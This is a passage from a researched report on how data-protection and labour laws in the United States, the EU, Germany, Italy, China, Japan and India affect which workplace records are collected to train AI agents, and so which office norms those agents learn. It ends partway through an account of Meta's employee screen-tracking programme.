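# How the law where data is collected shapes the workplace norms of AI agents

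## What workplace data teaches an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in software, such as reading files, sending messages and filling in forms. Companies use agents for bookkeeping, customer support, purchasing and other office work. Developers train them partly on workplace data, which are records of people doing their jobs, such as screen recordings, emails, chat threads, tickets, documents, and tasks that professionals have written or graded. Privacy and labour laws make these records easier to gather in some countries than in others, and much of the documented collection is American. An agent used in Germany or Japan may therefore have learned workplace norms from American data. There is only patchy evidence on whether this happens and how much the law contributes to it.

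An agent in the accounts department of a manufacturer in Stuttgart might find that a supplier has billed for 120 valves when the warehouse accepted only 100 and sent the rest back. Simple arithmetic is enough to spot the error, but the right response depends on custom. The agent could write to the supplier, tell the clerk who placed the order, go to the head of purchasing, or hold the payment and leave a note in the file. The invoice doesn't determine which to choose, so the agent has to rely on instructions or training.

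### How developers train an agent

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, that model's text ran to more than 10 trillion tokens, in many languages but with "strong English coverage". Manuals, forum posts and novels all show something of how offices run, and a model learns from them without anyone recording an employee. An agent could therefore behave like an American clerk simply because the web is full of American English, which makes it harder to tell whether the law where workplace data was collected shaped the agent's norms.

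Next comes imitation. The developer trains the model on recordings of people completing tasks, so that it produces the same actions. Commercial developers publish little about how they do this, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, set out an open version. Their software ran in the background on annotators' own computers and captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and a structured description of the screen's contents. A program then boiled the raw signals, often thousands per task, down to a short list of actions and paired each one with the screen as it looked just before. The dataset holds 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps. From such data the model learns

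$$P(a_i \mid I, s_0, a_0, \dots, s_i)$$

which is the probability of the next action $a_i$, given the instruction $I$ and all the screens $s$ and actions $a$ so far.

An agent trained on these pairs alone completed only 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out reasoning for every step. With that reasoning, other changes to the training method and a larger model, the success rate reached 45.0% on a revised version of the benchmark. The added reasoning matters for norms because a recording of a clerk forwarding an invoice to her manager doesn't show why she forwarded it. In a pipeline like this one, another AI model supplies the motive, based on whatever it has learned about why clerks do such things.

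The agent then practises in training environments, simulated workplaces where it attempts tasks and receives a score. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build these environments. Many environments are clones of office software such as Slack, SAP or Excel, and demand is growing for tasks like filing an expense report or updating customer records. Each task has a prompt and a grader, which may be a software test or a language model working through a checklist. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs also reuse successful attempts as examples for models to imitate, so a habit that graders reward once can reappear in later training data.

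For office work the checklist, or rubric, is probably the most direct way in for a norm. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, built a simulated online retailer of computer parts, complete with customers, orders, support tickets and company policies. Experts wrote the tasks and the rubrics. A language model checked each attempt, and the reward $r$ was the share of the rubric's criteria that the attempt met. If a rubric has $n$ criteria and the attempt meets $k$ of them, then

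$$r = \frac{k}{n}$$

The agent made 16 attempts at every task, and the procedure favoured those that scored better than the rest of their group.

In the valve example, suppose a rubric has five lines, four about the sums and one requiring the agent to inform the head of purchasing before it contacts the supplier. An otherwise perfect attempt that writes straight to the supplier earns 0.8, while one that informs the head of purchasing first earns 1.0, so training favours the second approach. If the fifth line instead required the agent to write straight to the supplier, training would favour that. Without the fifth line, both attempts would earn the same score, so the grade would not directly favour either one, and the agent would keep whatever habit it had learned from pretraining and imitation.

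Lessons of this kind carry over, at least in part, to tasks other than the ones that taught them. Mehta and colleagues trained a model called GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks, and its pass rate on tasks it had not practised rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved on outside benchmarks, including from 68.7% to 76.1% on one that simulates retail customer service. From graders, it learned the small documentation habit of including the order reference, carrier, expected delivery window, next steps and a contact in its emails about shipments. However, the outside benchmarks count tasks solved, so Mehta and colleagues demonstrated only that competence transfers, and they did not compare experts from different countries.

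Some rubrics come from language models rather than professionals. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote checklists of 7 to 20 items per question from reference answers in medicine and science. Such a rubric would reflect a model's idea of good conduct, and workplace norms only indirectly. OpenAI states that for GPT-5.5 it worked with experienced professionals on data representing real knowledge work, but it does not name the countries where they learned their profession.

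### Four workplace norms

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a rule or expectation of behaviour that members of a group share, and notes that the word can also mean what the group does on average. In offices, the two differ widely. If the handbook requires a file note after every call and most staff skip it, an agent trained on recordings from that office will learn to skip the note, while an agent trained with a rubric based on the handbook will learn to write it.

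Hierarchy norms govern whom to defer to. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in the director's forecast may point it out in the meeting or wait and raise it privately as a question. Survey researchers use "power distance" to measure the attitudes behind such choices. Escalation means passing a decision or problem to someone with more authority, inside or outside the organisation. A support worker who receives an unusually large refund request has to judge whether to approve it or take it to the team leader, and how long to try to resolve it alone first.

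Documentation norms cover what to write down. After a client agrees by phone to a later delivery date, some people confirm it by email and others consider the call enough. Consent norms cover whose permission to ask. An assistant who wants to record a meeting might ask everyone present or only the person chairing it.

These are norms among people, and people may not want an agent to follow all of them. Cheng and colleagues treat expectations between humans and AI as a separate category, and note that people may expect more deference from a machine than from a colleague. Participants in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) were unsure where an agent belonged in the hierarchy. One wondered whether the usual rule against interrupting should apply to an agent that always had the right answer. Another proposed a code of conduct for agents, like the one for employees, with room for each team's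 own culture. Local practice among humans is therefore an imperfect guide to how an agent should behave, though it is the obvious place to start.

### Which records carry which norms

Input signals carry the least information about workplace norms. The actions in Wang and colleagues' dataset are all items like click, scroll, drag, type, press a key and wait, and none of these differs between a message to a superior and a message to a friend. When Meta began recording its American staff to train agents, its spokesperson similarly described the data as mouse movements, button clicks and dropdown menus, according to *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026). Screen images carry more, because if an email is open, the recording includes its text, its recipients and the moment the worker chose to send it. A long recording also preserves the order of actions, so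 it can show a documentation norm, such as whether a clerk updates the log before or after releasing a payment.

Message threads contain much more evidence of hierarchy. The standard evidence comes from the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Georgia Tech's *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012) describes how Eric Gilbert analysed some 500,000 messages among about 150 employees and found phrases that reliably predicted whether a message was going up or down the hierarchy. For example, "thought you would" tended to appear in messages going up, and "you gave" in messages going down. *Author Commitment and Social Power* (2018) uses the same archive, with ranks taken from Enron's organisation charts for 13,724 pairs of employees, to study whether people hedge more when they write to someone more powerful. A model that learns to write such emails is therefore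 exposed to wording that varies with rank, but neither study tests whether it would go on to defer to managers. One company's archive also can't separate what was American about Enron from what was peculiar to the firm, although Gilbert's team removed phrases that looked specific to it.

Tickets and approval chains should be the best data for teaching an agent when to escalate. They record who passed a problem to whom, after how long and above what sum, and who approved a payment before it was made. Finished documents show the conventions for what to write down, but they show little of what happened before the final draft. Staff of AI companies can also be a source. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions that the company may use data derived from its employees' use of internal models.

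People can write all four norms directly into tasks and rubrics. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, has a category called "Escalate to the person who decides", with 49 checks across 37 tasks, and another for keeping records accurate and current, with 37 checks across 29 tasks. To pass an escalation check, the agent must bring the problem promptly to the decision-maker. In a firm where staff are supposed to tell their own supervisor, who then passes the problem up, the same act might count as going over the supervisor's head.

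Even routine work such as invoice checking involves workplace norms. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent matches six supplier invoices against purchase orders and goods receipts, lists the discrepancies and posts only the invoices that match. The grade covers the list and the postings, and the agent hardly has to choose whom to tell. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has models build an automated screen that flags invoices for a human to stop and review. Two of its scores are the accuracy of the flags and the share of bad invoices caught. Missing a bad invoice lowers both scores, while flagging a good one lowers only the accuracy. The scoring therefore favours a norm of referring invoices to a human, which is sensible for an accounts department.

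These benchmarks measure agents and do not train them, but training rubrics take much the same form. A set of tasks can also reflect a particular country even when no surveillance was used to collect it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) based its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and chose its 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the GDP of the United States.

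Of all workplace norms, consent is the one that agents are least able to learn from records. Every annotator in Wang and colleagues' project signed a consent form, but they did so before recording began, so the signing doesn't appear in the screens and actions from which the model learned. A strict consent law can therefore change who appears in the data without adding any examples of workers asking permission. Agents would have to learn to ask permission from messages in which people do so, or from a grader who checks for it.

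### Three meanings of jurisdiction

An agent's "jurisdiction" can mean the place where the recorded worker sits, where the company is established, or where people use the agent. European law can apply on any of these grounds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers companies with no European base if they monitor the behaviour of people in the Union. It also covers data processing in the context of a company's European establishment, wherever the processing happens. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers organisations in the Union that deploy AI systems, as well as providers elsewhere whose systems' output is used there. The article also lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers.

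OpenAI and Anthropic both name a Dublin company as the provider of their models in the EU, so an agent trained on data from a clerk in Ohio can have a provider in Ireland and a customer in Stuttgart. The clerk matters most for the agent's norms. The source country is the country whose workplaces supplied the data, and the deployment country is the one where the agent works. Even a worker's location can be a misleading guide to the norms in the data, since a contractor in Manila may grade tasks to an American client's guidelines.

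### From law to behaviour abroad

The law on data collection can shape how agents behave in other countries only if each of four steps holds: the law affects what data is collected, the collected data affects the makeup of the training data, the training data affects the agents' behaviour, and that behaviour carries over to use abroad. No known study has traced a norm through all four steps. The existing evidence concerns individual steps, and each can fail separately.

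Suppose clerks in Ohio who find a billing error write to the supplier themselves, while clerks in Stuttgart take it to the head of purchasing. Suppose also that the law lets employers record clerks fairly freely in Ohio but makes this harder in Stuttgart. The legal difference matters only if it leads developers to record in Ohio and give up on Stuttgart. They might instead pay German accountants to write tasks, which involves no monitoring of employees. Or they might never have looked beyond Ohio because of language and convenience, in which case the law changed nothing.

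If the recordings do come from Ohio, their influence then depends on their weight in the training data. OpenAI lists web text, partners' archives, private datasets, users' interactions and AI-generated data among its training sources, alongside the professionals' work, and gives no breakdown by country. A few thousand recordings could have little effect among so much other data, but they could also matter far more than their number suggests, because they show the task the agent will perform.

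It is also unclear whether the agent now writes to the supplier when left to itself. Showing that the recordings caused the habit would require comparing two agents that differ only in where their workplace data came from. Mehta and colleagues' results make it plausible that practice and grading set working habits, but they don't show whether those habits differ by country.

Finally, carry-over means that the agent acts as people in the source country would when people in the deployment country would act differently. When the agent in Stuttgart emails the supplier about the 20 missing valves, that is carry-over only if its human colleagues would have gone to the head of purchasing instead, which someone has to check. The agent may also never act on the habit it learned. In *AppSci-Bench*, the material doesn't include the rule for stopping an invoice, so the model has to get it from the person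 who commissioned the work. An agent that asks the Stuttgart firm whom to tell, or finds the answer in its instructions, can follow the local rule even if clerks in Ohio do something else.

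## What the law lets employers record and reuse

Statutes, court rulings and regulators' statements show what employers may do with workplace data, but not what they collect. Many companies don't do everything the law allows, and some ignore its bans. Legal texts therefore help only with the first step in tracing how a law affects AI agents' behaviour abroad, which is finding out whether it changes what data developers can get.

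To compare the countries, suppose the manufacturer in Stuttgart and a similar firm in Ohio each employ forty accounts clerks. Each firm wants to record the clerks' screens, emails and chats for three months and train an agent on the result. Each also wants to use ten years of archived mail, and an AI developer has offered to buy a copy of everything. Recording, reuse and sale are legally separate acts, so a firm may be allowed to do one but not another.

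### The clerk in Ohio

The federal Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to email and other electronic messages in 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally intercept communications, but interception is generally lawful if one party has agreed to it. If the clerk in Ohio agrees, the firm can capture both sides of her correspondence with the valve supplier, and federal law doesn't require anyone to tell the supplier. Employers usually get this agreement by having new staff sign a computer-use policy. Courts sometimes infer it when an employee knows about the monitoring and keeps using the system.

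The act also has a business exception, which excludes telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business from its definition of an intercepting device. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls, and a supervisor listened in on her private call about a job interview elsewhere. The appeals court held that the employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it was personal, and that her consent to the monitoring of sales calls did not extend further. Continuous screen recording will pick up private messages, and the exception's wording fits telephones better than software, so the firm in Ohio would do better to rely on broad and explicit consent.

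The law gives employers even more freedom with archived email. Interception means capturing a message in transit, while stored messages fall under a separate statute, the Stored Communications Act, which exempts whoever provides the email service, often the employer. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court accepted that an insurer could search the stored email of a man who sold its policies, because the messages were on the insurer's own system.

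No general federal rule limits a firm to using its recordings for their original purpose. The firm can use security footage as training data, or sell it, unless a contract, a promise to staff or a sector rule such as health privacy law prevents this.

Connecticut, Delaware and New York also require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Under New York's law, in force since May 2022, employers must give new staff written notice, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. The law doesn't give staff a right to refuse the monitoring.

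California's Consumer Privacy Act goes much further, and has applied to employees in full since January 2023, when an exemption lapsed. A larger business must tell a clerk what it collects and why, and its use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose or to a compatible one that it has disclosed. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions, and can opt out of its sale, which includes exchanging it for anything of value. A clerk in Los Angeles could therefore keep her data out of a deal with the AI developer, a right her colleague in Ohio lacks. But the Californian employer doesn't need to justify the recording before it starts, and a clear notice that names AI training as a purpose probably meets most of the law's requirements.

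A union can give workers a say in workplace recording anywhere in the country. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain with its workers' union before installing hidden cameras, and similar reasoning could apply to screen recorders. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so for most office staff the employer's policy determines what is recorded.

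### The clerk in Stuttgart

Under the GDPR, the firm needs one of six legal bases before each use of personal data. One is that the use is necessary to perform the employment contract, but paying a clerk requires only her bank details and not a recording of her screen. To record her screen, the firm is left with consent, which is rarely valid between employer and employee, and legitimate interest.

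A firm that relies on legitimate interest has to carry out an assessment. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes its three parts: the interest itself, whether the processing is necessary, and how the interest weighs against the rights of the people concerned. The first is the easiest to establish. The commission had asked the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, how companies could show that legitimate interest was appropriate for AI training (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The board accepted that it could be appropriate, depending on the case. CIPL (2025), a privacy think tank, argues that it is often the most appropriate basis.

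Necessity is harder to show. Developers can hire people to perform accounting tasks for recording, as the OpenCUA project did with other computer work. If staged tasks would serve the purpose, the firm would struggle to show that it needs three months of real correspondence from forty people. It could fairly reply that staged work lacks the escalations and awkward messages that make real records valuable, but those same messages weigh heavily against the firm when its interests are balanced against those of the people recorded.

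Two cases suggest how courts would weigh them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an engineer whose employer had recorded his messages on an account meant for customers, including messages to his fiancée and brother. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his private life, even though the employer had banned private use of the account. It told national courts to check whether the employee had advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had, and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

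The German Federal Labour Court's keylogger ruling of 2017 comes closer to the test case. An employer told its staff that it would log and permanently store their use of its systems. It then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots, which is close to what developers use to collect training data. The court held that, despite the notice, recording a web developer in this way without a concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct violated his rights, and it refused to let the employer use the logs to justify firing him. That employer wanted evidence for a dismissal, and a court might be more lenient with recordings that no manager sees. But continuous recording was a large part of the problem, and an agent's developer also wants to record continuously.

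Reusing archived mail is subject to purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not later be used for an incompatible one. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the relationship between the parties, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and the safeguards. Suppose the Stuttgart clerk wrote to a supplier in 2021 to get a credit note. Using her email to build an internal tool for the same accounts department is at least related to her reason for writing it. Selling it to a developer of general-purpose agents is much harder to connect to that reason.

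Even testing software with employee data can make an employer liable. A German company tested Workday, a cloud system for personnel records, with its employees' data. Its agreement with the works council covered names, work contact details and a few other items, but the company also transferred salaries, home addresses, tax numbers and marital status. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's basic principles. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded one employee €200 for the loss of control over his data. The total would be substantial if thousands of employees could claim the same amount.

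Article 88 of the GDPR allows for these agreements by letting member states set more specific rules for employees' data, either by law or by collective agreement. The rules must add real protection. In a 2023 case about live-streamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse, the Court of Justice held that a national provision does not qualify if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. The ruling also cast doubt on the similarly worded federal provision for private employers. The answer to the test case can therefore differ between member states, and it is partly unsettled even in Germany.

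### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

A clerk's signed consent solves most of an employer's legal problems in Ohio but may solve none of them in Stuttgart, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. The European Data Protection Board said in its 2020 guidelines that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fear of consequences. The board allowed exceptions. For example, if a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, the employer can ask the staff who sit there for consent, as long as those who decline are just given an equivalent desk elsewhere.

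A screen-recording project could copy that arrangement. Clerks who refused would keep the same duties, and ideally their managers would never learn who they were. Under German law, an employee's consent may count as freely given if it brings her a legal or economic advantage, or if she and the employer pursue the same interest, so a bonus for volunteers might be acceptable. But a bonus could also put pressure on the clerks who need the money most, and in a department of forty it would be hard to hide who was getting it.

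Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a labour-law blog essay on the EU's proposed changes to its data protection and AI laws, argues that employees can't meaningfully refuse biometric checks at work once the checks become a condition of entry. It concludes that data protection law, which lawmakers designed with consumers in mind, is the wrong tool for the workplace and that labour law should set the limits. An employee who objects to screen recording has to find another job, which is harder than deleting an app.

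One objection to discounting an employee's consent is that it treats her as less able to judge her own interests than a freelancer, who can sell recordings of her own screen to an AI developer. The usual answer is that a freelancer who refuses risks one assignment, while an employee risks her livelihood. That seems right for most people, but a freelancer who gets all her work from one platform may be no freer to refuse than an employee. Governments also disagree about how much to trust consent at work. According to *Tackling the challenges of AI and data privacy in the workplace*, a survey of several countries by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Vietnam's new privacy law makes voluntary, informed and specific consent the normal condition for processing employees' data.

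Even freely given consent would leave two problems. First, the GDPR lets an employee withdraw consent at any time. The developer can then delete her recordings, but removing their influence from a trained model is much harder. Once data has entered training, according to the Wolters Kluwer essay, "you cannot unmix it". Second, she can consent only for herself. Her inbox also contains messages from suppliers, colleagues and customers who haven't consented, and the firm would still need a legal basis for their data.

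In Europe, lawful consent tends to produce recordings of volunteers and contractors doing prepared tasks. These recordings may clearly show an agent how to match an invoice, but they are less likely to show it workplace norms, such as how a junior clerk tells her boss that he has approved the wrong invoice.

### Works councils and the Italian rule

In Germany the firm also has to deal with its works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read this to cover any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, which clearly includes a recorder that captures screens and messages. The Stuttgart firm therefore can't switch the recorder on until the works council agrees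 or a conciliation board, with members from both sides and a neutral chair, decides in its place.

So the works council cannot veto the project outright, but it can delay it and bargain over its terms. It might insist that the software record only the invoicing program, that no manager see the footage and that no copy leave the company. The last condition would end the sale to the AI developer. Each condition also changes what an agent could learn. If the recorder leaves out chat, for example, the training data loses most of its evidence about hierarchy.

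The right applies only where employees have elected a works council, and many smaller firms have none. It also depends on the employer's ability to monitor. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court declined to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did there. Someone could make the same argument about recordings that go straight to an outside developer, but it would be much weaker because the employer itself installs the recorder, whereas staff choose to visit a website.

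Italy has a comparable rule in Article 4 of its Workers' Statute of 1970. Employers may use equipment that can monitor workers remotely, but only for organisational and production needs, workplace safety or the protection of company property. They must first reach an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, get permission from the labour inspectorate. Since 2015 the article has exempted the tools that employees use to do their work. Accounting software falls under that exemption, but a recorder running on top of it probably doesn't, since a clerk can do her job without the recorder. The statute lets employers use the information they collect for purposes connected with the employment relationship, and training a commercial agent doesn't seem to be one of them.

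The rule can apply even to records of who wrote to whom. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority advised employers not to keep email metadata, such as sender, recipient and time, for more than about 21 days unless they had gone through the Article 4 procedure. Ten years of this metadata would be a rich source of data on how employees escalate problems, but an Italian firm might not be able to hold it lawfully. Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, requires employers to inform staff when they use AI for monitoring or other employment decisions. Hogan Lovells notes that the new law has not loosened the Workers' Statute, and that the government still has to work out how the two apply together.

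### China, Japan and India

On paper, China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because it does not recognize legitimate interest as a general basis for processing data. An employer may process staff data without consent where that is necessary for the employment contract, or for human resources management under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. Payroll qualifies, but building an agent that checks invoices seems not to, so the employer would probably need consent, fresh consent if the purpose changed, and separate consent to pass the data to another company. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require consent to use personal data in training, unless another law provides otherwise, but they cover services offered to the public, not tools a firm builds only for its own use. The authorities may not enforce these rules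 strictly against employers.

Japanese law relies more on employers announcing why they collect data. Under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, an employer can collect ordinary personal data without consent if it specifies and announces the purpose. It needs consent to use the data for anything else, and generally also to give it to a third party. It doesn't need consent to give the data to a contractor working on its behalf, so a Japanese firm could hire a developer to build an agent for the firm from recordings of its staff. The firm would normally need the staff's consent before the developer could use those recordings for its general models. The government has been working on amendments that would relax some of these consent rules for statistics and AI development. According to Hogan Lovells, Japan has no separate statute on AI in the workplace. The country's AI Promotion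 Act sets out principles and encourages companies to cooperate.

India is closer to the American position. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets employers process data for employment purposes without asking employees for consent. *AI-Powered Workplace Governance* (Omkar, 2026) calls this deemed consent, and adds that employers remain bound by purpose limitation and data minimisation, and that profiling beyond legitimate employment purposes may attract the regulator's attention. It is unclear whether training an agent counts as an employment purpose. The question is not yet pressing, because the government's November 2025 timetable gave organisations eighteen months before the main duties apply. Employers therefore have considerable freedom for now, though in the country's many back offices serving foreign companies, clients' confidentiality clauses may restrict them more than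 the privacy law does.

The law therefore isn't always more permissive in the United States than elsewhere, and it also varies among other countries. An Indian employer may currently have more freedom to record and reuse data than a Californian one, and a Japanese employer can record on terms that a German works council would probably reject.

### Mail that an agent can reach

Workplace data can also reach a developer without any recording project, through an agent that someone has connected to an email account. Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed this route on 4 December 2026 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The commission is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Several of these companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools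 extracted from private messaging services. The commission told them that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

The commission's reasoning focuses largely on the people who write to an agent's user. The user may have chosen to connect the agent, but these people are unlikely to know that it exists or that it can read their messages. The commission called such training a serious intrusion for both users and non-users. It also warned against training on health data and other sensitive categories unless the training fully complies with the GDPR, and some of the companies made commitments on that too.

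The statement concerns people's own email and messaging accounts. It names no companies and doesn't mention employers or work accounts, but much of its reasoning also applies to workplace mail. The supplier who writes to the Stuttgart clerk about twenty missing valves knows as little about an agent in her inbox as a friend writing to a private address would. The GDPR has no exemption for business correspondence, and under *Bărbulescu*, messages on a work account can still be part of someone's private life.

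With a work account, however, the employer usually decides whether to connect the agent, and it can warn staff and even suppliers. Order confirmations are also less intimate than messages between friends. A developer could argue that a filtered set of purchasing emails is not what the commission meant by private communications. That argument might succeed, but developers now know the regulator's general view, and many would probably rather not use European mail.

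The statement has limited legal weight because it reports discussions and commitments, not a formal decision, and no court has tested the commission's reading. The commission has also been more accommodating about other data. In March 2025, LinkedIn told it that it planned to train its AI on European members' data. LinkedIn then narrowed the training, made it more transparent and offered an opt-out, according to LexisNexis (2025). The commission gave no formal approval and kept monitoring.

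The commitments may cover only Europe, since the commission's authority comes from EU law, but the statement does not specify where they apply. If so, they could make the geographical imbalance worse. A developer could keep training on American users' correspondence, where its terms and American law permit, while nothing from an agent's work in a European inbox would be used to train the next model.

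### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon loosen some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, recognising the development and operation of AI as a possible legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions: necessity, a balancing test, data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

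The member states at first opposed the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they had taken an explicit stance against it. By September a leaked draft had brought the idea back as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The article is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

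Under the text the Council adopted, as summarised in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's own interests, as this legal basis requires, and people would keep the ordinary right to object. Sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. Office mail contains a lot of such data, including sick notes and messages about union meetings.

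The privacy group noyb is much more critical of the article. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans", and the group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, because legitimate interest has always included a balancing test. But noyb has a point about how the test would work in practice, because once the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, a regulator will find it harder to tell a company that its interest is too weak. noyb also notes that the safeguards in the Council's version only refer to duties that would apply anyway, whereas the Commission had offered an unconditional right to object.

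According to noyb, Germany supported the position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more specific, and the German objections it describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

Supporters want certainty above all. In September, thirteen mostly central and eastern European organisations complained in a joint letter, IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), that an earlier draft had moved the recognition of legitimate interest out of the binding text. They argued that developers, especially small ones, face long and costly assessments whose outcome may differ between member states. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Ireland, which chaired the Council's negotiations, promised lower compliance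 costs and more innovation. The Commission expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

Trade unions and their researchers object that the savings come at workers' expense. In Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025), Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute argued that Article 88c would strengthen employers' reliance on legitimate interest when they use personnel records, log files and communications to build AI. That is almost exactly the Stuttgart firm's project, although Ponce Del Castillo was thinking of systems that schedule and assess workers. ETUCE, the education unions' federation, responded to the leaked draft in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), warning that the article would create a presumption in favour of AI companies and open up data on students and on teachers' communications and performance. The European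 Trade Union Confederation's statement *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* also rejects the economic argument, saying that none of the proposals would strengthen competitiveness.

Another objection to the Commission's proposal is that it could weaken enforcement. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past cases of workplace data abuse. In one, Uber drivers had used the GDPR's right of access to find out how the platform's systems treated them, and an Amsterdam court upheld their claims in 2023. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec conclude that such requests would become easier to refuse. A thought experiment about four cases can't show how courts would rule, but the mechanism is plausible. A clerk who suspects that her emails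 have gone into a training set has few ways to find out other than an access request.

The Omnibus could also affect the sale to the AI developer. Under the Council's version, as Cornelißen explains, data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a buyer who can't identify the people behind them, though a company that only processes the data on the employer's behalf would stay under the GDPR. The change could make European workplace data much easier to buy and sell, at least for tickets and approval logs. It is harder to hide people's identities in emails and screen recordings, because people sign their messages, mention colleagues and describe events that an outsider could look up.

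Reusing archived mail would remain difficult, since Article 88bis supplies a legal basis but does not abolish purpose limitation. The Commission's proposal offered a possible way around this by defining scientific research broadly enough to include commercially motivated technological development. Ponce Del Castillo warned in Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that employers could relabel workplace data processing as research. The Council's drafters then narrowed the definition and required research to be autonomous and independent. The signatories of the IVSZ letter regretted this change.

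The package would not change national labour law either. Ponce Del Castillo, who thinks it would weaken workers in practice, acknowledges that it does not formally amend the EU's labour rules. The Stuttgart firm would still have to negotiate with its works council, and an Italian one with its unions. Both Ponce Del Castillo and noyb expect large American companies to gain the most. That might matter less for whose habits agents learn, because an agent that an American developer trained on German clerks' records would still learn German office practice.

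## Where the workplace data has come from

Evidence of what companies record in practice comes from company documents, help pages, press investigations and papers that describe datasets. Most of it concerns the United States, which may partly reflect uneven reporting. Many journalists cover American AI companies, whose staff leak memos in English, while a bank in Pune or Shenzhen could record work in its back office without anyone abroad noticing. Companies also rarely confirm that a particular batch of records was used to train a model.

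### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The fullest account of an employer recording its own office staff to train agents concerns Meta. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the April memo, from a channel of Meta's AI unit, that announced the programme to employees. Software on the work computers of US staff would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots while they used a designated list of apps and websites. According to the memo, employees only had to do their daily work. Meta's models still performed poorly at basic tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and a spokesperson said they needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers.

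Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that US staff could not opt out of the tracking, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). The article attributes the exemption of European staff to the GDPR. This explanation is the outlet's own guess, though a natural one, and Meta has given no public reason for exempting them.

The programme was larger than the announcement had suggested. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May 2026, based on internal documents, that the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees working from home complained that the tool had used up a month's internet quota within days. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold confirmed the approximate number of apps but would not tell Reuters how much data the company was collecting.

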